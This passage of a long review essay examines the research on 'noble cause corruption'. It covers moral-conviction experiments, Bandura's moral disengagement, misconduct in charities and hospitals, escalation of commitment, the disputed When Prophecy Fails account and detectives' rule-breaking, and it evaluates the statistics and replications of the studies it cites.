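The main finding therefore depends on three pens. Mullen and Nadler reported that the difference between 3 of 12 and 1 of 28 was statistically significant. By an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 7% of the time, which is not significant by the usual standard. The comparison within the pro-choice group is stronger, at about 2%, but it would be considerably weaker if one student had kept a pen by mistake. Most of the missing pens were taken by students with no moral conviction, after an acquittal.

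The experiment also can't separate conviction from strength of attitude. To count as having a conviction, a student had to support legal abortion at least moderately and score near the top of the moral scale. The comparison group therefore included students with no strong view on abortion. Mullen and Nadler had too few students with strong convictions against abortion to include them in the analysis.

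In Mullen and Nadler's second study, 106 people recalled someone else's immoral act, a frustrating experience or a typical Tuesday. They then flipped a coin in private, knowing that tails would let them earn extra money in a quiz. Tails was reported by 76% of those who had recalled an immoral act, 63% of those who had recalled frustration and 60% of those who had recalled a typical Tuesday. Only the first figure differed significantly from 50%, and Mullen and Nadler took this as evidence that recalling the immoral act had increased cheating. But testing that claim requires comparing the groups with each other, and chance could easily produce differences of this size (p is roughly 0.2 to 0.3).

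If the effect is real, it doesn't fit noble cause corruption well, because keeping a pen does nothing to advance abortion rights. Mullen and Nadler's theory predicts that a detective will start padding her overtime claims after a court frees someone she is sure is guilty. That would be closer to the drift described earlier, from disillusionment with the courts to corruption for profit, than to serving a cause.

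### Cheating for someone else's benefit

*White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) measured how often people lied when a lie would help someone else. One person saw a die roll and reported the result, truthfully or not, to a second person, who then guessed the number. A wrong guess changed both people's earnings. About a third of people lied when a successful lie would cost the liar $1 and earn the other person $10. About half lied when it would earn the liar $1 and the other person $10, and about two thirds lied when it would earn each of them $10.

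Of the three readings of a good cause set out earlier, "motive" fits the first group, since these people gave up money to lie for someone else. More people lied when the liar gained a dollar, which could mean that helping a stranger had removed an inhibition, or that some people wanted the dollar. About a third wouldn't lie even when both players would gain $10, so a good result was not enough to overcome their objection to lying.

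Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split*, found evidence that sharing the proceeds removes an inhibition against cheating. People exaggerated their performance on a task more when they had to share the proceeds with a stranger than when they kept everything, which greed alone would not predict. In most of the experiments, people also thought the exaggeration was less unethical when they shared.

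Private gain still seems to matter more than the benefit to others. In *Between Me and We*, Klein, Thielmann and colleagues (2017) had people report coin tosses for a prize. Across six conditions, the participant's own share fell and the benefit to others rose by the same amount. Both amounts affected cheating, but people's own profit had the larger effect.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), the main meta-analysis of joint cheating, covers 10,923 participants in tasks where people can lie together for profit. They lied more when it harmed no third party, when their partners lied, and as the task went on. The first result suggests some caution about applying laboratory findings on cheating to the police. In most of these experiments, cheating only costs the researchers money, whereas a detective who plants a pistol on a suspect sends him to prison, though the detective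 may think the suspect deserves it.

Retractions have damaged this field. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known paper reporting that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, after other researchers showed that it contained fabricated data. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely were among its five authors. Journals retracted three more of Gino's papers in 2023, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Both deny fabricating data. *Self-serving altruism?* (2013), a much-cited paper by Gino, Ayal and Ariely, reported that people cheat more when more others benefit. It was not one of the four retracted papers, but researchers outside that group have tested similar ideas, so there is little reason to rely on it.

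The larger problem is that people who lie to earn $10 for a stranger are being generous, and nobody knows whether they would lie more for a cause they believed in. An experimenter could test this by measuring people's convictions a week ahead, as Mullen and Nadler did, and then letting them misreport die rolls to earn money for a group on their own side, a neutral charity or themselves. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of these conditions would take about 390 people in each.

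### Conviction as protection

Moral conviction can also stop people from doing wrong, particularly when someone in charge tells them to do it. Even young children say that hitting and stealing would still be wrong if a teacher allowed them, although they accept a teacher's authority over matters such as where to sit. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most people obeyed orders to give someone what they thought were painful electric shocks, and Milgram concluded that few people can resist authority even when it conflicts with basic morality. Skitka and colleagues object that Milgram never asked his participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the participants who saw it in moral terms were the ones who refused.

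The evidence about pressure from other people is better. Most people in a group move toward the majority view, but several experiments have found that people with strong moral convictions do so less, even when they have to disagree in public. In at least one experiment, this result held after adjusting for attitude strength. So an employee who thinks deceiving customers is morally wrong should be harder to recruit into a fraud than one who merely knows company policy forbids it.

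Skitka and colleagues explain this independence by suggesting that people with strong convictions keep their distance from those who disagree with them, and so have little wish to learn the right answer from them. That would make a committed person resistant to outsiders and opponents, but it gives no reason to expect her to resist colleagues who share her convictions and propose to break a rule for the sake of those convictions.

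Most of these studies also measured convictions about outcomes, such as whether abortion should be legal, rather than about rules, such as never framing a suspect. A detective with a strong conviction against framing people should refuse when her partner hands her the pistol. But if she is strongly convinced that killers must go to prison, the same independence may help her ignore the prosecutor who tells her not to tamper with the evidence.

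## Moral disengagement and misconduct inside mission-driven organizations

The people in the experiments above mostly acted alone, among strangers. In a charity or a police force, a boss who wants results and colleagues who share the cause can help someone justify breaking a rule in ways she might not have thought of herself. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is about such justifications. Researchers have tested it largely with questionnaires in ordinary workplaces, and only a few have studied misconduct in organizations that exist to do good.

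### Bandura's eight mechanisms

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argued that people normally hold back from wrongdoing because they expect to condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this restraint without giving up their moral standards. He described eight mechanisms for doing so, which change how people see the act itself, their responsibility for it, its consequences or the victim.

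Suppose a charity manager reports to the foundation funding her clinics that they vaccinated 10,000 children last year, when they vaccinated 8,000. Each mechanism would give her a different excuse.

| Point in the chain | Mechanism | What the manager might tell herself |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | "This grant keeps the clinics open, and the clinics save lives." |
| The act | Euphemistic labeling | "I'm only rounding up." |
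| The act | Advantageous comparison | "Other charities invent whole clinics." |
| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | "The director told me to hit the target." |
| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | "Six of us approved that report." |
| Consequences | Distortion of consequences | "The foundation will never miss the money." |
| The victim | Dehumanization | "Those people are just cash machines." |
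| The victim | Attribution of blame | "They set an impossible target, so they brought this on themselves." |

Bandura thought the three mechanisms that change how a person sees the act itself were the most powerful set. A manager who blames the director may still think falsifying the report was wrong, but one who believes the false figures save children can be proud of them. Moral justification can therefore give people a motive for misconduct as well as remove an inhibition against it.

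Bandura was also wary of defending harm by weighing it against its benefits. This defense requires judging that gentler methods won't work and that the harm will prevent greater suffering. Both judgments depend on forecasts, and he warned that a preference for violent options often biases people's view of how grave a threat is. The first judgment is also one of Klockars's conditions for a Dirty Harry problem, so a person who dismisses honest alternatives too quickly can wrongly conclude that she faces one.

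Experiments support some of the mechanisms. In a 1975 study by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor performance with electric shocks, which the experimenters never delivered. Supervisors were harsher when they shared responsibility for the punishment, and when they had heard the problem solvers described in dehumanizing terms. The same year, Diener and colleagues found that people behaved more cruelly when aggressive acts had a harmless-sounding name. The experimenters supplied these excuses in advance, so participants can't have made them up afterward. But Bandura relied mainly on historical evidence for moral justification, the mechanism closest to noble cause corruption, citing examples such as soldiers and people who committed atrocities for a religion or a nation.

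Disengagement usually happens gradually. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions. The guard used to think about it after getting home, but in the end "it was just another job". The charity manager might start by counting children who made an appointment and never came.

Organizations can make moral disengagement easier by dividing work into small tasks that each look harmless. Bandura noted that people in authority avoid asking questions that would turn up incriminating answers. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) treats moral disengagement as something that can belong to an organization as well as to the people in it. On that view, new employees might learn the organization's excuses for misconduct as they learn the job.

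### How questionnaires measure the tendency

Early questionnaires on moral disengagement were for particular groups, such as children, athletes or computer hackers. Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, wanted a short one that would suit any adult. They tested 74 statements on 454 full-time workers, kept 47 and gave those to another 194 adults. From the answers they built versions with 24, 16 and 8 statements, divided equally among the eight mechanisms. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "People who get mistreated have usually done something to bring it on themselves."

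The result is a single score for how readily someone uses such excuses in general. Moore and colleagues checked whether the answers fitted one general tendency or eight separate ones. Both models fitted about equally well, so they chose the single tendency, which was simpler and closer to Bandura's theory.

This choice makes the questionnaire less useful for studying noble causes, because moral justification contributes only an eighth of the score. The longest version includes the statement "Playing dirty is sometimes necessary in order to achieve noble ends", which comes close to defining noble cause corruption, but both shorter versions seem to omit it. The remaining moral justification items are about spreading rumors to defend people you care about and lying to keep friends out of trouble. A detective willing to plant a gun on a man she thought was a murderer could still disagree with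 both.

### What the scores predict

Moore and colleagues compared people's moral disengagement scores with the unethical behavior they admitted to, a decision to commit fraud, a self-serving decision at work, and misbehavior that their supervisors and coworkers reported. The average correlation with these outcomes was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.41), so the scores account for about 9% of the variation in misconduct, which is respectable for a personality questionnaire. Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, had a correlation of 0.22, and its confidence interval overlapped with the one for moral disengagement.

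The questionnaire measures disengagement as a lasting trait, so a high score means that someone is probably prone to misconduct. Bandura meant his theory to explain how decent people come to do harm in particular circumstances, and studying that requires asking people how they excused a particular act. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, reviewed workplace research of both kinds and found that measures of the trait and measures of the temporary state were similarly related to misconduct.

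Neither kind of correlation can show whether the excuse came before the act. Suppose everyone at the charity fills in the questionnaire, and the managers who inflate their figures get the highest scores. They may have had excuses ready and so felt free to inflate the figures, or they may have inflated the figures first, felt bad and then taken up the excuses. They might also care less about honesty than other people do, which would lead them both to cheat and to agree with cynical statements. Giving the questionnaire before people have a chance to cheat helps only a little, since a high score may come from earlier cheating.

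*Moral Self-Efficacy and the Routinization of CWB* reports a study that surveyed employees several times. CWB, or counterproductive work behavior, is misconduct that harms an employer or coworkers. Employees who had misbehaved tended to become more morally disengaged, and those who were more disengaged tended to misbehave later. So an excuse made after one act can help bring about the next. The pattern did not hold for employees who felt able both to question the assumptions behind their past conduct and to control what they did next.

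This research mostly concerns ordinary misconduct, such as fraud for personal gain. The correlation of 0.30 is evidence that people who readily excuse their own wrongdoing behave worse at work. It is very little evidence about whether serving a good cause is a more effective excuse than blaming a bad boss.

### Misconduct for the employer's benefit

Around 2010, the management researchers Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham developed the idea of unethical pro-organizational behavior, in which an employee breaks laws or widely shared standards of proper conduct in order to benefit her organization or its members. An employee who destroys incriminating files to protect the company fits this definition. It excludes employees who destroy files to hide their own theft or who mislead a customer by mistake.

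Researchers usually measure this behavior by asking people whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good. Their answers show what they will admit to, which may differ from what they do.

One suspected cause is organizational identification, the extent to which people see belonging to the organization as part of who they are. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior*, combined 67 samples totaling 20,957 people and found that both organizational identification and moral disengagement were linked to this kind of misconduct.

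*A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* (2026) is much larger, covering 410 studies and 140,808 people. It divides the influences on employees into those that attract them to the organization and those that put them under stress. Both were associated with more misconduct. Identification with the organization partly explained the effect of attraction, and moral disengagement partly explained the effect of stress. If this is right, an employee who loves the organization may cheat for it out of loyalty, while one who fears missing a target is more likely to need an excuse. But the analysis models correlations between its measures, so it is also weak evidence of which came first.

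Identifying with an employer is also different from believing in a mission. People can be devoted to a soft-drink company without thinking it serves a good cause. Someone who believes in a charity's mission can care little for the charity itself, and might be the first to report that it was inflating its vaccination figures. People who lie for an organization can also benefit personally, for example by earning a bonus.

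### Telling workers that their employer gives to charity

University of Chicago economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni ran a field experiment on whether an employer's good works make its staff behave worse. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images, and did not tell them they were in a study. Quartz reports that workers received 10% of their pay in advance and were still paid for images they marked as illegible. Workers could therefore cheat by taking the advance and leaving, or by marking readable images as illegible.

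Some workers read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programs. Some of them also read that the donation was on the workers' behalf. A control group read nothing about donating.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) studied more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them cheated when the employer gave to charity. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 workers would have cheated anyway, about 25 would cheat after the donation, rather than 44. List and Momeni attribute the increase to moral licensing and suggest that the donation made workers feel they had done some good.

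Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* gives figures from an earlier version of the study with more than 3,000 workers. Cheating was 20% more common when workers saw a message about giving, and 30% more common when the donation was made on their behalf. The quality of the transcriptions did not change significantly. In a further experiment, List and Momeni cut the wages of two groups and gave more to charity instead. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity and by 53% when 29% did. This looks like stronger evidence because cheating increased with the size of the donation, but the pay cuts could also explain the increase.

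The main result also depends on the message's wording. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, point out that it was statistically significant only when the message said that the employer was donating on behalf of the workers. If licensing is the explanation, workers apparently have to feel that the good deed is partly their own.

Burbano and Chiles ran an experiment on the same marketplace in 2019 and predicted the opposite result. Their 3,907 workers had to fill in contact forms on five interior designers' websites. For a bonus, workers could also phone the designers and either leave a message or ask survey questions. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the websites and phone numbers and made sure nobody picked up, so anyone who reported survey answers had made them up. Some workers had read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to improve the community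 and the environment. Others had read that it was committed to honesty, or had been warned that it would check some of the work.

Among workers who read no message, 22% skipped at least one website and 10.7% claimed a false bonus. Among those who read only about the employer's giving, the share who skipped a website was two or three percentage points lower, and 8.7% claimed a false bonus. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Burbano and Chiles found a significant reduction in skipped websites after adjusting for other characteristics of the workers, including how long each person took to do the job. Skipping websites shortens the job, so adjusting for time may have distorted the result. Their experiment is good evidence that hearing about an employer's generosity doesn't cause a large increase in cheating, but weaker evidence that it reduces cheating.

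They did find one pattern that resembles licensing. Workers who said they volunteered and donated more were about three percentage points more likely to skip websites and four points more likely to claim false bonuses. The workers had described their good works after finishing the job, so those who had cheated might have exaggerated to feel better. Burbano and Chiles therefore asked again four months later, under another employer's name. About half the workers answered, and the pattern was the same. Burbano and Chiles acknowledge, however, that people who lie about phone calls may also lie about giving to charity.

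The cheating by List and Momeni's workers served no cause, as in the laboratory experiments on licensing. The workers also hadn't chosen the employer for its mission, and people who pick a job because it does good may react differently. Chicago Booth also describes an experiment in which Hedblom, Hickman and List hired 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities. Telling applicants that the work would help underprivileged children raised interest in the job by 26%, and the people it attracted worked faster and for longer hours. Chicago Booth reports other research by Sam Yam and colleagues, who found that helping at work made people feel entitled to misbehave only when they had helped because of outside pressure, which isn't why a true believer at a charity helps.

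### The NGO halo effect

De Bruin Cardoso has studied wrongdoing inside charities and other nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). She argues that people in these organizations can come to glorify the organization's mission, its morals and its staff, which she calls the NGO halo effect. In *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2025), she, Muel Kaptein and Lucas Meijs propose how each kind of glorification can lead to misconduct.

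The first route is moral justification, in which people think the mission is so important that the end justifies the means. The charity manager's false report would be an example. The second is moral superiority, in which people put the organization's own morals above the law or the norms of the surrounding society. They might ignore a country's privacy law because they are sure they handle patients' records responsibly. The third is moral naivety, in which people assume that anyone who works for such an organization must be good, so they neglect checks and dismiss signs of trouble. A bookkeeper could then steal for years because auditing her would seem insulting.

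De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues looked for these routes in interviews with 34 NGO staff and volunteers (*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior*, 2024). The interviews produced 151 cases of unethical behavior of 17 types, and the researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo effect.

| Route | Share of cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | 22% | 33 |
| Moral superiority | 25% | 38 |
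| Moral naivety | 45% | 68 |
| None of these | 8% | 12 |

The most common route is also the least like noble cause corruption. The bookkeeper who steals is committing ordinary corruption, and her trusting colleagues fail to look because they believe in the cause, not because they are breaking a rule for its sake. Bandura's senior officials also fail to ask obvious questions, but they do so because they suspect the answers, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether someone did not ask out of trust or suspicion.

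The 92% figure shows that the framework can describe most of the misconduct that people in charities remember, but without a comparison group, the researchers can't tell whether the halo caused it. People in a software company may also trust their colleagues too much and ignore complaints about them. If similar interviews there linked 80% of cases to the same routes, moral goodness would explain much less. The study would also need to include charities where people glorify the mission and no misconduct occurs.

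In a separate 2023 survey, 256 charity employees strongly believed that their cause was sacred and extraordinarily important, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. That supports the first half of the theory, that people in charities glorify what they do. But the survey has a similar gap, because this finding doesn't show whether those who glorify their work most also behave worst.

### Whether charities offend more than firms

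None of these studies shows that mission-driven organizations offend more often than others. *Examining the Efficacy of Accountability Systems in Preventing Nonprofit Misconduct* (2022) looks for features of nonprofits that are associated with misconduct. It covers 215 American nonprofits with confirmed or alleged misconduct, identified through the watchdog Charity Navigator. Because the sample includes only nonprofits already linked to misconduct, it can't show whether nonprofits offend more often than other organizations.

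Figures on fraud losses would be of limited help in comparing charities with firms. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners estimated in 2010 that fraud cost businesses worldwide $2.9 trillion a year, as Moore and colleagues note. Even a reliable breakdown of such losses into charities and firms would mostly count people stealing from their employers. It would leave out the vaccination manager, whose lie brought her employer money. The comparison would also depend on who gets caught, since a charity that never audits its bookkeeper will report little fraud.

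The most relevant comparison comes from *Differences in consumer-benefiting misconduct by nonprofit, for-profit, and public organizations* (Burbano and Ostler, 2021), a study of how American hospitals manipulated the system for allocating donated livers. A hospital can make a patient look sicker than she is, which moves her up the waiting list. She benefits, but the liver she gets might have gone to someone who needed it more.

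Public hospitals did this least. For-profit hospitals did it for any patient who could pay, and nonprofit hospitals did it for the patients their mission was to serve. In a 2018 working paper, Burbano and Ostler had argued that the three types differ because their legal rules and main stakeholders give them different aims, and so different reasons for misconduct.

Of all the research, this comes closest to showing noble cause corruption by whole organizations. Nonprofit hospitals also earn money from transplants, so money may also have been a motive. But if it were the only motive, we would expect nonprofits to have gamed the system for anyone who could pay, as the for-profit hospitals did.

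## Why people persist with a failing cause

Someone who believes in a cause has little reason to cheat for it until their plan is failing and honesty would mean giving it up. Putting more into a failing plan is called escalation of commitment, and most research on why people do it goes back to one experiment.

### Staw's investment experiment

In Staw (1976), *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, 240 business students played a financial executive at a fictional company. Half read about the company's two largest divisions and chose one to receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that a previous executive had already made the choice. All the students then saw five years of results, which were randomly assigned to show either that the chosen division had done well while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

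Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. So students who had made the original choice gave the division more money when it had failed than when it had succeeded.

After a division failed, students who had chosen it themselves gave it over $3 million more than students who had inherited the choice. When the division did well, the gap was less than $1 million. The choosers presumably thought their division was the better one, while students who inherited the choice might have preferred the other. But that should raise the choosers' funding after a success as well as after a failure, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger after a failure. Stubbornness could.

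Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had limited success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which people choose a division and see it fail, and observed no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

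Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined more than 35 years of research on the proposed causes of escalation in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. Overall, people put more into a failing project when they were responsible for starting it and when more had already been spent. If journals favored positive results on escalation, as they did on moral licensing, these average effects are too high.

In a later review, the same team looked at entrepreneurs with failing ventures, government agencies with underperforming programs and climbers in bad weather on Everest. Sleesman reports that one factor, positivity, appeared consistently across these settings. One case was an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. People who think their work will save lives probably have more of this positivity than most.

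### Self-justification, sunk costs and certain losses

Suppose a founder has spent $10 million of her investors' money developing a cheap refrigerator for vaccines, and it doesn't keep them cold. There are three common explanations for why she might continue the project.

One reason people persist is self-justification. Stopping would mean admitting that they were wrong to start, so they continue. Staw explained his result this way, and the explanation applies only to people who feel responsible for the original decision.

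Another explanation is that she treats the $10 million as a reason to continue, because stopping would waste it. Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and hold that it should not affect the decision, since it is gone whether or not she continues. Dislike of waste does seem to influence people. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered report, repeated three studies of it and got the original result in two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

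The last explanation is that people take risks to avoid a certain loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. The founder's loss is certain if she stops, but she might still avoid it if she continues.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody else takes over. A new chief executive has no bad decision of her own to defend, so the self-justification explanation implies that she will close the project. But she may still hate to waste $10 million, or see closing as a certain loss. Likewise, a detective who takes over the murder file could still feel that his department's year of work must not go to waste.

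The evidence that handing the decision to a new person helps is mixed. In the first of two experiments reported in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) found no evidence of an effect that was stable over time.

### Gambling with other people's money

The founder may also have a sound selfish reason to go on. Suppose $2 million of the investors' money is left. If she closes the company, the investors get that money back and she gets nothing. If she spends it on a final redesign, there is a 10% chance that the company will be worth $12 million, half of it hers, and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing.

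| | Close now | Redesign (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $0 | $0.6 million |
| Investors | $2 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $2 million | $1.2 million |

The redesign loses $0.8 million on average. Even without bias or pride, the founder would still prefer it, because she shares the winnings and the investors pay for the loss.

Now suppose she also counts the children a working refrigerator would save. If she values that benefit at S million dollars, then by her own accounting the redesign beats closing whenever

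0.1 × (12 + S) > 2

which means whenever S is more than 8. A refrigerator that saved thousands of lives could easily be worth more than $8 million to the world, so she might even be right. But she chose the value of S, and she probably chose the 10% as well. If the true chance of success is 1%, S has to be more than 188. A large enough mission can justify almost any gamble, and the founder is poorly placed to notice that her estimates are too generous.

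### Whether a good cause makes it worse

We can't tell from most research on escalation whether people persist more when the project does good. The students in Staw's study, for example, were funding two divisions of an ordinary company and had no special reason to care whether either succeeded.

In the closest work on this question, Rebecca Schaumberg and Scott Wiltermuth argued in 2014 that people's desire to see themselves as moral makes them more likely to keep investing in a failing project when it is meant to help others. D.A.R.E., an American program that teaches schoolchildren to avoid drugs, is a plausible example. It kept receiving large sums into the 2010s, although studies since the 1990s had suggested that it didn't work.

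A direct test would repeat Staw's experiment but vary what the money is for, so that some people fund a malaria drug and others a hair dye with identical finances. The researcher would have to show that being responsible for the first decision increases later funding more for the malaria drug than for the hair dye. Showing only that people put more into the failing malaria drug wouldn't be enough, because that could be reasonable when more is at stake. By the formula used for the licensing experiments, adapted to compare two differences, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects would take about 3,100 people in total, split into four groups.

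### When Prophecy Fails

A book about a UFO group was for decades the standard evidence that believers redouble their efforts when proved wrong. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

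No saucers came, and early that morning Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), followers who had turned reporters away now went looking for them. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who have each other's support respond to disproof by recruiting. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. The self-justification account of escalation draws on the same idea.

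*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, drawing on the researchers' notes, which had recently been unsealed in Festinger's archive. The group was already recruiting before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine, and members had pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved. *When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman, and the book counted this as part of a quiet period. It used the hour and a half she spent on an Air Force sergeant on December 18 to illustrate her efforts to convert people.

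The researchers also influenced what they were meant to observe. Martin's followers thought Riecken had special spiritual standing and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead gave a speech about everything he had given up, saying "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the canceled flood only after this.

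This is strong evidence against the book's main claim, because it comes largely from the researchers' notes. Kelly's evidence that belief collapsed afterwards is weaker. The group did break up, and Martin's 24 volumes of later teachings don't defend the prophecy. But Kelly says Martin recanted when she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. That sounds more like she was revising what she had believed so that she wouldn't have been wrong, which is roughly what dissonance theory predicts. The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*: Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly anticipates this objection and argues that, by the book's own standard, only belief in the specific prophecy should count.

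People who believe in a mission may not treat evidence against their plan as evidence against the mission. For example, a founder could admit that her company's refrigerator doesn't work and become even more certain that only her company can solve the problem it was meant to solve.

Most other groups have not behaved as the book predicted. A 1962 study of Pentecostals whose predicted apocalypse did not happen found that they kept their beliefs but did not start recruiting more. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that groups most often end after a failed prophecy, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. Groups that based the prophecy on scripture did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

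Defenders of dissonance theory reply that it never depended on one case. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, write that the theory did not predict that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. Simply Psychology's *Cognitive Dissonance* lists the five conditions Festinger and his colleagues set: strong conviction, costly commitment, a specific prediction, undeniable disproof and support from fellow believers. The Harmon-Joneses also cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later reported stronger faith in his divinity. This experiment was more controlled than observing a UFO group, although the experimenter couldn't randomly assign belief in the article.

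Experiments on dissonance have had replication problems of their own. In 2024, a large group of laboratories asked students to write in favor of a tuition increase. Under the theory, students who feel free to refuse should shift their opinions more. Students' opinions did shift toward what they had written, but those given more choice shifted no more than those given less. Critics answer that even the students given little choice felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) defended the study in *When Replication Fails* and pointed to small samples throughout the older research. The dispute matters for Staw's result too, since self-justification also depends on people feeling that they made the choice.

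### From persistence to concealment

A comment on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* objects to Kelly that Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory better than Martin did, because they campaigned to spread it after seeing their prediction fail. But Kelly argues that they knew the book's central claims were false. If so, they may have kept their faith in the theory, but they also hid the evidence against it, which the theory did not require them to do.

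Most escalation is merely wasteful. Persistence is honest as long as the people who fund it, or who could stop it, know what the person in charge knows. If the founder shows her investors the failed tests and they still want to fund a redesign, she has done nothing wrong, even if the redesign is a bad bet. But honesty isn't always enough, since an AI company that openly continues a race it calls dangerous still endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

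We can learn little from the experiments about when people start to lie, because Staw's students had no investors to deceive and no way to hide the results. The worked example suggests one answer: people conceal failure when they need the consent of someone who would refuse if told the truth. The investors would get $2 million from closing and only $0.6 million on average from the redesign, so they should refuse if informed. If the founder thinks their refusal would lead to children's deaths, she also has a moral justification for not telling them.

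Once she has lied, stopping becomes harder. Suppose the lie will come out unless the company succeeds, and will then cost her $3 million in penalties. Closing the company would now cost her $3 million. The redesign would cost her $2.1 million on average, because she has a 10% chance of gaining $6 million and a 90% chance of losing $3 million. Before the lie, the redesign was worth $0.6 million more to her than closing, and now it is worth $0.9 million more.

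A bigger penalty widens this gap. Punishment, which Klockars thought was the only safeguard, may deter the first lie, but it also gives someone who has already lied a reason to keep going. If confessing right away cut the penalty to $1 million, closing would become her better choice. Without a way out like this, she has to hope for a success large enough to cover the lie, as the people who hid the losses at Theranos and FTX may have done.

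## Rule-breaking by police officers who believe in the job

The founder in the last example hid her failed tests from investors who could have stopped her. Much of detectives' rule-breaking likewise consists of hiding things from the judges, defense lawyers and supervisors they answer to. Researchers have studied it by watching small teams at work, asking officers which colleagues they would report, and reviewing convictions that courts later threw out.

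### Two teams of detectives

Loyens spent 21 months with two investigation teams, of about 11 and 16 detectives, in a West European country she doesn't name. The teams mostly investigated illegal employment and residence, which often took them to brothels. She watched them for almost 300 hours and interviewed 20 people about dilemmas they had recently faced. Of about 400 dilemmas, 25 were about whether to follow a rule.

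| Area | Dilemmas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of suspects and undocumented people | 9 | Splitting up a case file so that a suspect sees little of it |
| Choice of judge | 6 | Waiting until a favorite magistrate is on duty |
| Accuracy of reports | 4 | Leaving out an event that would have forced the police to step in |
| Calling the immigration service | 4 | Letting an undocumented worker stay in exchange for information |
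| Work with labor inspectors | 2 | Using the inspectors' warrant to get into a brothel |

The detectives called the first example a "cut off". In that country, once a case passes to an examining magistrate (a judge who directs the inquiry), suspects have a right to inspect most of the file. If detectives were tapping the phones of a six-person gang and arrested one member, he could read the file, learn about the taps and warn the other five. So the detectives kept a separate file for each suspect or offense. The arrested man could read only his own file, and the taps could continue. Sometimes the detectives tipped off a foreign police force to make the arrest, so they didn't have to open a file to anyone.

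Loyens wasn't sure that cut offs were illegal, but she thought they defeated the purpose of the law, because a defense lawyer can't challenge police methods he doesn't know about. The detectives agreed that a democracy must treat suspects fairly. They also said the investigation would fail without cut offs, and one called them a "practical solution". In Bandura's terms, this was moral justification and euphemistic labeling.

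Detectives appealed to some higher purpose in at least 16 of the 25 cases, by a count of those Loyens describes. One said that borrowing the inspectors' warrant was "of course totally illegal" but that the detectives had a good reason, since they knew something bad was going on inside.

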